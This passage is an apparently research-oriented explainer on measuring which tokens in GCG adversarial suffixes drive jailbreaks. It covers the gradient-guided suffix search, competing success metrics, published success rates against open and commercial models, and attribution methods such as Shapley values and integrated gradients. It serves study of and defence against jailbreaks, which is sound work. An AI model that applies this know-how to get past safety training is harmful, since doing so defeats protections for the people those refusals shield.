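# Token-level attribution in adversarial suffixes: which tokens drive a jailbreak and how that is measured

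## Adversarial suffixes and how their success is scored

An adversarial suffix is a string, found by automated search, that an attacker appends to a harmful request so that a safety-trained language model answers instead of refusing. Most suffixes are unreadable mixtures of word fragments, punctuation and code. They contain no apparent argument or disguise, so a reader cannot easily tell which parts make the attack succeed. Token-level attribution assigns each token a score for its contribution to the attack. These scores depend on how success is defined, and researchers define it in several ways.

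### Tokens, refusal training and the layout of a prompt

A language model operates on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. A token can be represented as a one-hot vector, a row of zeros with a single 1 at that token's position in the vocabulary. The model first converts this vector into an embedding, a list of numbers (often thousands of them) that later layers use in their calculations. It then uses the whole sequence so far to calculate how probable each token in the vocabulary is as the next one. The model adds one of them to the sequence and repeats the calculation. Attackers care so much about how a reply begins because its first words become part of the input for everything after them.

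A model that has only learned to continue text will continue harmful text too, so developers add safety alignment or refusal training. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2024) describes this as a fine-tuning phase that guides the model towards responses humans judge safe and towards refusing harmful queries. A jailbreak is an input that gets round this training. People write many jailbreaks by hand, for instance as role-play or fiction, but an adversarial suffix has no human author whose intent could explain a given token.

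In a suffix attack on a chat model, the input often begins with a system prompt from the developer. The user's message comes next, with the harmful request in its original wording and the suffix directly after it. Then come the chat-template tokens, which are fixed formatting tokens that separate the user's message from the reply. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) divides the input in the same way and traces much of the attack's effect to the template tokens. Because each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, the suffix can affect what comes after it but not the model's encoding of the request.

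### How the search finds a suffix

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced the search behind most of the suffixes that attribution studies examine, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). The attacker fixes the length of the suffix in advance (20 tokens in the original experiments) and chooses a target opening, the affirmative first words of a reply, such as "Sure, here is" plus a restatement of the request. The search then tries to make that opening as probable as it can. If $x$ is the prompt with its suffix and $y_1, \dots, y_H$ are the tokens of the target opening, the loss to be driven down is

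$$L(x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{H} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}).$$

At each step, GCG uses gradients to estimate roughly how replacing each token in the suffix would change the loss. These estimates serve only to shortlist single-token swaps. GCG then runs the model on a sample of the shortlist, measures the actual loss for each swap, and keeps the one with the lowest loss. Zou and colleagues repeated this for 500 steps.

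A token's presence in the finished suffix is weak evidence that it still matters to the attack. The suffix has a fixed length, so every position holds a token whether or not the attack needs one there. The search also picked each token for its effect alongside the tokens around it at that step, and it may have replaced many of those since.

The gradient shortlist is older than chat models. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) used it against a classifier that sorts news articles by topic. Changing one letter in the word "mood" moved an article from "World", at 57% confidence, to "Sci/Tech" at 95%. The method estimates the best swap with one forward and one backward pass through the model, whereas testing swaps directly would take a separate run for each candidate. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) extended the idea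 to short strings that work on any input. One of these triggers, the single word "nobody", was tested on pairs of sentences in which the first implies the second. When it was added to the start of the second sentence, a model labeled 99.43% of the pairs as contradictions.

Wallace and colleagues used triggers to study models as well as to attack them, and one of their results bears on how much individual tokens contribute to an attack. Their sentiment classifier correctly labeled 86.2% of positive reviews without a trigger, 46% with a one-word trigger, and 13% with a ten-word trigger. One well-chosen word could therefore cause more than half the drop in accuracy that ten words caused.

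### Three outcomes that a token can contribute to

GCG optimises the log-probability of the target opening, which is also the easiest outcome to work with. The log-probability is an exact number, it registers small changes, and computing it does not require the model to generate a reply. However, it covers only the first few words of the reply. A suffix that amounted to "never mind, tell me a joke" would also make "Sure" a likely first word, so Zou and colleagues had the target opening restate the request.

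The other two outcomes concern the reply the model actually produces. Both are used to calculate the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that a stated scoring rule counts as answered. The simpler rule looks for refusal keywords. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) counts a reply as a successful jailbreak if it contains none of 30 listed refusal phrases, is at least 10 characters long and does not begin with an error or block message from the provider. This rule costs nothing to run, which matters with about 215,000 replies to score. It errs in both directions, since a reply can include a listed phrase and still comply, or refuse in words that are not on the list.

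Judge models, which grade the reply as a whole, are now the mainstream method, according to *JailMeter* (2026). Much of the case for them comes from *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), which found that earlier scoring methods significantly overstated success relative to human judgment. Part of the reason was that jailbreaks that get past safety training tend to make the model less capable, so it complies but produces little of use. In the version of the StrongREJECT rubric given in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), the judge answers whether the model explicitly refused and rates from 1 to 5 how convincing and how specific the reply was. The rubric also tells the judge to round up when in doubt. Ben-Tov and colleagues use a fine-tuned StrongREJECT classifier that grades replies from 0 to 1. They count 0.65 and above as success, 0.35 and below as failure, and anything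 between as borderline.

These measures of success can give the same token very different scores. Suppose someone asks for a message that would trick people out of their bank passwords and appends a 20-token suffix. The model gives the target opening, "Sure, here is a message", a probability of 90%. Its reply starts with those words but then breaks off with "I can't help with stealing passwords." Deleting the seventh token lowers the probability of the opening to 20%, and the whole reply becomes "I can't help with that." Measured by the log-probability of the opening, the seventh token has a large score of about 1.5 (ln 0.9 − ln 0.2). Its score is zero under the keyword rule, because both replies contain "I can't", and also under a judge, because neither reply contains a usable message.

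The reverse is possible with a suffix that does extract the message. Deleting a token may leave the probability of the opening at 90% but turn the rest of the reply into a refusal. That token scores zero on the first outcome and high on the other two.

Some replies affirm and then refuse. Ben-Tov and colleagues put these in a separate class of failed attacks and give the example "Sure, I'll help you. I cannot." The keyword rule and the judge can also give different results. In an experiment in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), a GCG suffix made two Qwen2.5 models (14 and 32 billion parameters) comply, but their replies were about other subjects, such as Marvel characters and fitness tips. Average harmfulness on the requests used to build the suffix was 0.049 and 0.026. A keyword rule would presumably have counted many of those replies as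 successes, and an attribution based on it would have credited tokens for changing the subject.

Over whole benchmarks, refusal-keyword matching and LLM judges give very different attack success rates. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, scored the same attacks on Qwen2.5-0.5B with both methods and found a success rate of 93.3% by refusal keywords and 62.6% with GPT-4o as judge.

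Judge models are better than keyword matching, but the measured success rate depends on which judge is used. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana, 2026) found that changing only the judge model could move a reported success rate by up to 82 percentage points. In a small comparison in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), the judge released with the HarmBench benchmark agreed with human labels 82% of the time, and another judge, ShieldLM, 69%. The direction of the errors also matters, because false positives directly inflate the success rate (*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, 2026).

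Binary verdicts also complicate attribution. The GPT-4 judge in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (2026) returns only "Complied" or "Refused", and counts incoherent or evasive replies as failures. Deleting a token from one prompt therefore either flips the verdict or changes nothing, so a modest contribution can be measured only by averaging over many requests.

### Where suffix attacks stand in 2026

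In the first experiments, Zou and colleagues optimised one suffix for each of two open models, whose weights anyone can download. They used 25 requests to build each suffix and tested it on 100 new ones. The suffixes worked on 98% of the new requests for Vicuna-7B and 84% for Llama-2-7B-Chat. Suffixes built on open models also worked on commercial systems. When a request counted as answered if any of several suffixes worked, the rate was 86.6% on GPT-3.5 and 46.9% on GPT-4, but only 2.1% on Claude 2.

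*Sockpuppetting* (2026) reports that published GCG success rates on Llama-2-7B range from 23.7% to 88%, and attributes the spread mainly to randomness in the search. In the paper's own runs on Gemma and Llama-3.1, GCG succeeded about as often as the request without a suffix, although an early-stopping rule may have weakened the attack slightly.

The cleanest recent comparison is in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (Bosco and Srinivasan, 2026). Bosco and Srinivasan ran GCG with the same settings on three open models of similar size, optimizing a separate 20-token suffix for each request over 500 steps. The table shows their results alongside those of Tan and colleagues.

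| Model | By refusal keywords | By a judge model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 93.3% | 62.6% (GPT-4o) | Tan and colleagues |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 68.7% | 39.9% (GPT-4o) | Tan and colleagues |
| Mistral-7B | – | 41.0% (Llama Guard 3); 16.0% (ShieldGemma) | Bosco and Srinivasan |
| Qwen2.5-7B | – | 6.7% (Llama Guard 3) | Bosco and Srinivasan |
| Llama-3.1-8B | – | 0.0% (Llama Guard 3) | Bosco and Srinivasan |
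| GPT-OSS-20B | – | 4.0% (GPT-4o) | Tan and colleagues |

The 41.0% in the Mistral row comes from only 100 requests, with a 95% confidence interval from 31.9% to 50.8%, and a second judge scored the same replies at 16.0%. In a follow-up experiment, Bosco and Srinivasan attribute a similar gap to the affirmative opening, which their main judge can mistake for compliance. If so, a judge's grade partly measures the first outcome, whether the reply opens affirmatively.

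The zero for Llama-3.1-8B is better read as the result of one configuration than as evidence that the model is immune. The suffix experiment that failed on the larger Qwen models reached an average harmfulness of 0.28 on Llama-3.1-8B, on requests that the search had not used. Tan and colleagues conclude that success falls as models grow, but their three models come from three different families and they say their search was short, so size is only one possible explanation.

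Commercial models from 2025 mostly resist suffixes optimized on other models. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) tested GCG strings optimized on the open model Qwen3-4B. It used them for prompt injection, a related attack in which the attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent processes. The strings succeeded roughly 25 to 36% of the time on other Qwen models, less than 2% on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and at most 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Hijacking an agent's task differs from overcoming a refusal, so these rates are only a loose guide to how well jailbreak suffixes transfer.

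A low success rate for plain GCG is also poor evidence that a model is robust in general. Andriushchenko and colleagues adapted their attacks to each model and reported 100% success on the leading models of 2024, with GPT-4 as the judge.

In practice, attribution research can study only a narrow range of models. Computing gradients and intervening inside a model require access to its weights, which rules out the commercial systems. Researchers also need attacks that succeed often enough to analyze, and plain GCG produces those most readily on small open models. Ben-Tov and colleagues did their main analysis on Gemma2-2B, which has about two billion parameters, and most of the evidence on individual suffix tokens comes from models with two to eight billion.

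## What it means for one token to contribute, and what gradients estimate

A token contributes to an attack if the attack would have worked less well without it. To measure that, researchers have to run the model on a version of the input without the token, which the attacker never used. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) showed that 26 existing methods for explaining models all rest on this idea. The methods differ in how they remove part of the input, which behaviour of the model they measure, and how they turn the measurements into a score for each part. For a suffix attack, the behaviour is usually the log-probability of the target opening or a verdict on the reply. The other two choices can change a token's score as much as the choice of behaviour does.

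### Leave-one-out scores and Shapley values

Let $N$ be the set of suffix tokens, numbered from 1 to $n$. For any subset $S$, let $v(S)$ be the outcome when only the suffix tokens in $S$ are present, with higher values meaning a more successful attack. The system prompt, the request and the chat-template tokens always stay in place. So $v(N)$ is the outcome with the full suffix, and $v(\emptyset)$ is the outcome with no suffix.

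The simplest score is the leave-one-out score, the drop in the outcome when one token goes and the rest stay:

$$\text{LOO}_i = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\}).$$

It takes $n+1$ runs of the model, one for the intact suffix and one for each missing token. A 20-token suffix needs 21.

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides the proceeds of a joint venture among the players. Imagine adding the suffix tokens to the request one at a time, in random order, and noting how much the outcome changes when token $i$ arrives. The Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders:

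$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \binom{n-1}{|S|}^{-1} \big( v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \big).$$

An exact calculation needs $v(S)$ for every subset, which means $2^n$ runs. For 20 tokens that is 1,048,576.

A three-token suffix can show how far the two scores can diverge. Suppose the attack succeeds with probability 0.8 when the suffix contains token C and at least one of A and B, and never succeeds otherwise. Removing only A or only B leaves the probability at 0.8, because the other is still present. Removing C reduces it to 0. The leave-one-out scores are therefore 0 for A, 0 for B and 0.8 for C.

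Shapley values average each token's contribution over the six orders in which the tokens can be added. The success probability jumps from 0 to 0.8 when C is added in four of those orders (ABC, ACB, BAC and BCA), when A is added in CAB, and when B is added in CBA. So C gets four sixths of 0.8, or about 0.53, and A and B get one sixth each, or about 0.13.

The table also includes two other scores that Covert and colleagues discuss. One is the effect of adding a single token to an empty suffix. The other, the Banzhaf value, is the average of a token's marginal contribution over all subsets of the other tokens, with each subset weighted equally.

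| Score | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Single token added to an empty suffix | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| Banzhaf value | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

All four rows are correct calculations from the same $v$. The zeros in the first row mean that deleting A or B alone from the complete suffix does not change $v$. They are misleading only if someone concludes that neither token matters and deletes both, which makes the attack fail. The Shapley values give A and B some credit, but they don't show that the attack cannot work without C, because 0.53 looks like a partial contribution rather than a requirement.

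Leave-one-out can also overcount. If the attack needed all three tokens, each would have a leave-one-out score of 0.8. The scores would add up to 2.4, even though the attack succeeds only 80% of the time. Each token's Shapley value would be about 0.27.

Shapley values always add up to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$, the whole effect of the suffix, a property game theorists call efficiency. They also have three other properties. Tokens that make equal contributions to every subset get equal scores, a token that never changes anything gets zero, and the scores for a sum of two outcomes are the sums of the scores for each. Covert and colleagues point out that leave-one-out and the Banzhaf value satisfy these three as well, so efficiency distinguishes the Shapley value from them. The total of 0.80 in the leave-one-out row is a coincidence.

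The Banzhaf value has a different advantage for text. Suppose another tokenizer had merged A and B into a single token. The merged token's Banzhaf value is 0.4, exactly the sum of the two old values. Its Shapley value is also 0.4, but A and B previously totaled only 0.27, so C's share falls from 0.53 to 0.4 although the attack has not changed. Its leave-one-out score is 0.8, whereas A and B each scored zero. Token boundaries are often accidents of how the vocabulary was built, especially in a suffix made of word fragments, so a score that depends on them deserves some suspicion.

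### Cheaper estimates and searches for subsets

Researchers rarely compute exact Shapley values for more than a handful of tokens. They can sample random orders instead, which takes about $n$ runs per order for a suffix of $n$ tokens. With 200 orders, a 20-token suffix takes roughly 4,000 runs. If the outcome is yes or no, and adding a token changes it from no to yes in 5% of orders and never the other way, the token's estimated score is 0.05 with a standard error of about 0.015. An error of that size is small enough to find a dominant token but hardly small enough to rank the minor ones.

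*TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) computes exact Shapley values without sampling. It treats the tokens in a source document as the players, to find which of them led a language model to write a particular word. To make the computation practical, it replaces the language model with a nearest-neighbour predictor, which guesses the next word by looking up similar passages in the document. Exact Shapley values for that kind of predictor take a number of steps that grows only with the square of the number of tokens. However, the scores describe the predictor, not the language model. Using such a substitute to explain what happened inside a particular safety-trained model during a jailbreak would assume, without showing it, that the scores also apply to that model.

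A different approach gives up scores for single tokens and looks for a set. Covert and colleagues describe methods that seek the smallest subset that still produces a given outcome $t$,

$$S^* = \arg\min_S |S| \quad \text{such that} \quad v(S) \ge t,$$

and others that seek a small set whose removal makes the outcome as low as possible. With A, B and C, and $t = 0.8$, the smallest sufficient set has two tokens, and there are two such sets, {A, C} and {B, C}. A method that returns only one of them makes the left-out token look irrelevant. The smallest set whose removal ends the attack is {C}.

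Finding the best subset exactly can again mean checking all $2^n$ subsets, so many methods learn a mask instead. They give each token a number between 0 (absent) and 1 (present), adjust all the numbers together by gradient descent, and add a penalty that pushes as many as possible towards zero. A learned mask can reveal that A and B substitute for each other, which deleting one token at a time cannot. But learning the mask involves testing inputs in which a token is, say, 40% present, which never happens in a real prompt.

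A compromise is to delete tokens in pairs. A 20-token suffix has 190 pairs, so testing each pair once takes fewer evaluations than sampling ten random orders. In the example, deleting A and B together lowers success by 0.8, while the effects of deleting each alone sum to zero. The difference measures how much the two tokens substitute for each other. This still misses any function that three or more tokens share.

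### What takes the place of a missing token

Computing $v(S)$ requires choosing what the model receives in place of a missing token, because a language model has no input that means "no token here". The main options are to delete the token and close the gap, replace it with a neutral token such as a full stop, set its embedding to zero or to an average embedding, or try many replacement tokens and average the outcomes.

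Deleting a token and replacing it measure different things. Suppose an intact suffix succeeds 80% of the time, deleting its seventh token lowers that to 10%, and replacing that token with a full stop lowers it only to 70%. The token's leave-one-out score is 0.7 under deletion and 0.1 under replacement. Together, the scores suggest that the attack needs something at that position but that this particular token adds little, which neither score would show alone.

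Deleting a token, unlike the other options, moves every later token up by one position. If the seventh of 20 suffix tokens is deleted, the 13 suffix tokens after it and the chat-template tokens that follow all shift. In models that encode the relative distance between tokens, such as the Llama and Gemma families, the template tokens are now one step closer to the harmful request. A drop in attack success could therefore come from the loss of the token or from the shift. HotFlip, by Ebrahimi and colleagues, deals with the same issue for single characters. It treats a deletion as a series of replacements, one for each later character in the word, and rescales the estimate because a long series is a larger change than one replacement. Deleting text and then retokenizing can also merge the neighbouring fragments into new tokens, which changes more than the token being tested.

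Substituting a neutral token keeps every position fixed but assumes that the token really is neutral. If the replacement itself helps or hinders the attack, the score measures the difference between the two tokens. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, describe a similar problem in image recognition. If the neutral input is a picture that scores zero for "elephant" only because someone tampered with it, the explanation will partly describe the tampering. They ask for a reference input that carries no signal. For text they recommend the all-zero embedding, arguing that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so zero represents a complete lack of importance. They concede that a zero vector is not a valid input to a text model, since no token has that embedding.

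Averaging the model's outcomes over many replacement tokens reduces the dependence on any one of them. This differs from inserting the tokens' average embedding, because a model's average outcome over many tokens can be far from its outcome at their average. Covert and colleagues argue for drawing replacements from what would plausibly appear given the rest of the input, and show that only this choice is consistent with the standard axioms of probability. Their argument depends on a distribution of natural inputs. An unreadable suffix has almost no probability under any such distribution, so it is unclear which tokens would plausibly appear between two of its fragments, and the case for their recommendation is much weaker here.

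Sundararajan and colleagues raise another worry about removal, in the context of images: the outcome may drop simply because the altered input is unlike anything the network was trained on. This worry is smaller in one way for adversarial suffixes, since the intact suffix is already unlike ordinary text. But the search tuned the suffix as a unit, so almost any change might weaken it, and a token's high score under a single stand-in could reflect that general fragility. A score that stays high under several stand-ins is much better evidence that the token itself matters.

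### How the token gradient estimates a swap

GCG has to estimate the effects of more token changes than attribution does. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 20-token suffix has about 640,000 possible single-token swaps, and at every step GCG uses the token gradient to estimate the effects of all of them at once.

To see how, hold every token fixed except the one at position $i$. The loss $L$ then depends only on the embedding at that position. Let $e_i$ be the embedding of the present token and $e_v$ that of a candidate $v$ from the vocabulary. A Taylor expansion around the present token gives

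$$L(e_v) = L(e_i) + (e_v - e_i) \cdot \nabla_{e_i} L + \tfrac{1}{2} (e_v - e_i)^\top H \, (e_v - e_i) + \dots$$

Here $\nabla_{e_i} L$ is the gradient, which lists how fast the loss changes as each number in the embedding changes, and $H$ holds the second derivatives, which describe how the gradient itself changes along the way. Dropping everything after the gradient term leaves the estimate that Wallace and colleagues used to build their triggers:

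$$\Delta L \approx (e_v - e_i) \cdot \nabla_{e_i} L.$$

Suppose, for example, that embeddings have only two numbers, the current token is $(1, 0)$, the gradient is $(0.5, -2)$ and a candidate replacement is $(0, 1)$. The difference between the tokens is $(-1, 1)$, and its dot product with the gradient gives the predicted change in the loss, $-0.5 - 2 = -2.5$. The candidate looks like a good swap. A candidate at $(2, 0)$ would have a predicted change of $+0.5$, so it would look like a bad one. Once the gradient is known, scoring each further candidate takes only one such dot product.

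HotFlip and GCG express the same quantity through one-hot vectors. Looking up a token's embedding in a table is equivalent to multiplying its one-hot vector by the table, and Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2025) explain in *ADAPT* that this equivalence makes the step differentiable. The derivative of the loss with respect to the one-hot entry for token $v$ is $e_v \cdot \nabla_{e_i} L$. The estimated effect of a swap is the candidate token's derivative minus the current token's.

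The subtraction does not affect the ranking of candidates at one position, because the present token's term is the same for all of them. GCG shortlists candidates separately at each position, so it can leave that term out. A method that compares positions has to keep it, because the term can differ from one position to another. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) describes a method that alters tokens in a written chain of reasoning so that a second model trained on the text learns less from it. The method picks the best combination of position and token in the whole text, so it uses the full difference. Comparing one-hot gradients between positions of a suffix requires the subtraction for the same reason.

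The gradient estimate is exact only for tiny changes to an embedding, but a swap jumps from one token's embedding to another's, and the points in between don't correspond to any token. If the loss curves between the two embeddings, the linear prediction is inaccurate, and Cardoso and colleagues found it noisy in practice. The estimate also covers only one swap at a time. Adding the estimates for two swaps ignores any effect they have on each other, so Ebrahimi and colleagues recompute the gradient after every change when they search for a sequence of swaps.

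### A good swap and an important token

The gradient was designed to estimate which token swap would help the attack, whereas attribution measures how much the current token matters. The two are easy to confuse because both seem to show which tokens the model is sensitive to.

Suppose that deleting the token at position 4 of a finished suffix raises the loss by 2.0, and no replacement would lower it. Deleting the token at position 9 leaves the loss unchanged, but one replacement would lower it by 0.3. A search should change position 9 and keep position 4, while an attribution should give nearly all the credit to position 4. Ranking the two positions by their best available swap would put position 9 first, which is the wrong order for attribution.

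This reversal is more likely in an optimised suffix, because the search has already made many of the good swaps. Where it found an excellent token early on, little improvement remains, so a score based on potential swaps will be low for the tokens that contribute most.

The literature does not always distinguish these questions. The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) presents HotFlip as an example of how explanations and adversarial examples are related, and illustrates it by highlighting the words of a sentence according to the gradient HotFlip uses to choose which word to change. *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (2020) describes the tokens that would most affect a prediction if changed as another view of token importance. This definition is reasonable, but it depends on replacement tokens that are not in the input.

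The same paper gives a good reason to distrust gradients as explanations. It altered text classifiers so that their gradients pointed at tokens the experimenters chose, while their predictions stayed almost the same. For a sentiment classifier, the chosen token was the first one in the input, and HotFlip typically wasted its first change on it. One change was enough to reverse the prediction for 31.7% of the texts in the original model, while a similar share, 31.4%, needed two in the altered model. Nobody has reason to think that developers of chat models tamper with gradients in this way, but the experiment shows that two models can respond almost identically to real inputs and still have very different gradients, so a gradient alone cannot establish what a token contributes to the response.

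### Gradient norm, gradient times input and integrated gradients

Researchers turn gradients into token scores in three common ways. One is to take the gradient norm, $\lVert \nabla_{e_i} L \rVert$, which is the length of the gradient vector. It measures how fast the loss would change if the token's embedding moved slightly in the most effective direction. The norm is never negative, so it cannot distinguish a token that helps the attack from one that hinders it, and the most effective direction may not lead towards any real token. Of the three scores, it depends least on the token actually present, which affects the norm only by changing the slope.

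Gradient times input brings the present token back in. Write $F$ for an outcome that is high when the attack succeeds, such as the log-probability of the target opening. The score is

$$e_i \cdot \nabla_{e_i} F.$$

Gradient times input is a first-order approximation of the leave-one-out score, where the token is replaced with a zero embedding. Setting $e_v = 0$ in the Taylor estimate gives an estimated drop in $F$ of exactly the gradient times the input. This takes one forward and one backward pass for the whole suffix, while computing the leave-one-out scores takes 21 runs. It also has both weaknesses, an artificial replacement and a linear estimate over a long distance.

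Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate the second weakness with a function of one variable that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the slope is zero, so gradient times input is also zero, even though moving $x$ from 2 to 0 would lower the function from 1 to 0. They argue that if two inputs differ in only one variable and produce different outputs, that variable must get a non-zero score, and gradients break this rule.

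Their remedy is integrated gradients. In place of the gradient at the input itself, the method averages the gradients along a straight line from a baseline input $e'$ to the actual input $e$:

$$\text{IG}_i = (e_i - e'_i) \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla_{e_i} F\big(e' + \alpha (e - e')\big) \, d\alpha.$$

For a suffix, the request and template tokens would keep their real embeddings while all the suffix tokens move together from the baseline to their real embeddings. In the one-variable example, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the average slope is 0.5. Multiplying that by the distance of 2 gives 1, the full change.

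That result is an instance of completeness: integrated gradients always add up to $F(e) - F(e')$, the difference between the outcome at the input and the outcome at the baseline. Completeness is the continuous counterpart of the efficiency of Shapley values. In practice a sum over points along the line approximates the integral. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the correct difference, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system because it was highly nonlinear. If the scores don't add up to the difference, the sum needs more points.

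Completeness fixes the total credit but not how it is divided among the inputs. For the smaller of two numbers, $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with a baseline of $(0, 0)$ and an input of $(1, 3)$, integrated gradients give all the credit to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is smaller all along the line from the baseline to the input. The Shapley values are one half each, because raising either variable alone leaves the minimum at 0. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers somewhat subjective. In the 2017 paper they also argued that integrated gradients are the only method of their type to satisfy certain desirable conditions. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that later work found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, and they supply other sets of conditions that do single out the method. A reader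 who doesn't find those conditions compelling has no mathematical reason to prefer integrated gradients.

All three scores also need an outcome that changes smoothly with the embeddings. They therefore work for the log-probability of the target opening but not for a judge's verdict on a generated reply, because generation picks discrete words. A deletion experiment can use either outcome. Gradient scores are informative about the full reply only to the extent that its opening predicts the rest.

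### A worked example of saturation

The flat function is artificial, but something very similar happens whenever a model is nearly certain. Let $a$ and $b$ state how far each of two suffix tokens is present, from 0 to 1, and let the attack succeed with probability

$$p(a, b) = \sigma(-6 + 6a + 6b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability, and its curve is steep in the middle and flat at the ends. The attack succeeds 0.2% of the time with neither token, 50% with one, and 99.8% with both.

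At the actual input, $a = b = 1$, the gradient for each token is $6 \, \sigma(6)\,(1 - \sigma(6))$, or about 0.015. Gradient times input is the same, since each input value is 1. Used to estimate the effect of removing one token, it predicts a fall from 0.998 to 0.983. The real fall is to 0.5, about 34 times as large. Adding the second-derivative term from the Taylor expansion barely helps, because the predicted fall is still only about 0.06. The steep part of the curve is too far from the input for these two derivatives to predict the drop.

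Integrated gradients from a baseline of zero do see the steep part. Along the line $a = b = \alpha$, the score for each token is

$$\int_0^1 6 \, \sigma'(-6 + 12\alpha) \, d\alpha = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\sigma(6) - \sigma(-6)\big) \approx 0.498.$$

The two scores add up to 0.995, the whole difference that the tokens make. They equal the leave-one-out scores only because the constant of $-6$ places a single token exactly halfway up the curve. If the attack is easier and the constant is $-3$, one token is almost enough by itself, and the two scores no longer match the leave-one-out scores.

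| Score for each token | $\sigma(-6 + 6a + 6b)$ | $\sigma(-3 + 6a + 6b)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.015 | 0.0007 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.498 | 0.047 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 0.498 | 0.476 |
| Shapley value | 0.498 | 0.476 |

In the right-hand column, the two tokens are now like A and B in the first example. Removing either one lowers the success rate by less than five percentage points, but removing both lowers it by 95. Leave-one-out understates their joint importance for the same reason as before, and the gradient understates it far more. So a token with a gradient near zero may be useless, may have a backup, or may be one whose removal would halve the success rate.

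The choice of replacement token matters here too. Suppose, in the left-hand column, that a supposedly neutral replacement contributes half as much as the original token, so $a$ falls to 0.5 instead of 0. The success probability then drops only to 0.953, and the leave-one-out score shrinks from 0.498 to 0.045.

Using the log-odds of success, $\log \frac{p}{1-p}$, as the outcome can remove some of the flatness. The log-odds are the expression inside $\sigma$, and removing either token lowers them by exactly 6, as their gradient predicts. Covert and colleagues mention log-odds as a common alternative to probabilities for explaining classifiers. The plain log-probability does not have the same benefit, because its gradient at the input is still 0.015 per token, while removing either token lowers it by 0.69. The log-odds of a real language model are not a simple sum over tokens, so flat stretches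 inside the network would remain.

### Why an optimised suffix is likely to sit where the gradient is flat

The search itself tends to create this situation. At each word of the target opening, the model gives every token in the vocabulary a raw score and converts these scores into probabilities. If the correct word has probability $p$, the derivative of the loss with respect to that word's raw score is $p - 1$, so its size falls from 0.5 when $p$ is 0.5 to 0.01 when $p$ is 0.99. The gradient for every suffix token depends on these derivatives. As GCG makes the opening more probable, it therefore shrinks the gradients that a researcher would later use to explain why the suffix works.

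If this were the only source of flatness, the scores of all suffix tokens would shrink together and keep their ranking. Comparisons between prompts would still be unreliable, since a suffix that makes the opening 99% probable would seem to have weaker tokens than one that makes it 60% probable. The ranking within a single suffix can also be distorted, because the target opening has several words. Other things being equal, a word at probability 0.5 contributes a signal 50 times as strong as a word at 0.99, so the gradient mostly reflects the words the attack has not yet made likely. A suffix token that made "Sure" nearly certain, which may be the decisive step, can therefore score below one that slightly affects a later word.

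Backup tokens create a different kind of flatness. GCG's loss does not penalize two tokens for doing the same job, and a second token that pushes the model further past the point of compliance still lowers the loss a little, so the search favors keeping it. The result resembles the right-hand column of the table, where the attack has a margin and no single token seems to matter much. Pruning experiments are needed to measure how often finished suffixes contain backup tokens, because the gradient at the finished suffix cannot show this.

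The loss is likely to be flat when the search ends, but this is not guaranteed. GCG may reach its last step while the opening is still improbable, and a suffix built for 25 requests at once may work reliably on some of them and barely on others. GCG can also get stuck because none of the swaps it tries lowers the loss, and the gradient may then still be large and point to a spot in embedding space where no token lies. A large gradient at such a position shows that the attack could improve if the vocabulary contained a suitable token, but not what the present token contributes.

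## How well gradient scores predict the effect of changing a token

Researchers can check a gradient score by changing the token, rerunning the model and comparing the result with the prediction. They have done this for token swaps and for interventions inside a model. No study found so far does this for deletions from a jailbreak suffix, the comparison that matters most for attribution, so the evidence is indirect.

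### Predicted and measured effects of a swap

Cardoso and colleagues tested GCG's gradient estimate in feature visualisation, which searches for an input that strongly activates a chosen direction inside a model. They took their directions from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations down into many separate features. One direction in Gemma 2 2B responds to text about magnets. The search swaps tokens in a ten-token prompt much as GCG does in a suffix, but it maximises the direction's activation instead of the probability of a target opening.

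For each of 50 directions, the study replayed the best and worst of six parallel GCG runs step by step. At each step, it drew 64 swaps from the 1,024 tokens with the best gradient estimates and 64 from the tokens the model predicted at that position, then ran the model on all 128 and recorded which swaps actually raised the activation. The replay followed each run's original path, so both sets of candidates started from the same prompts.

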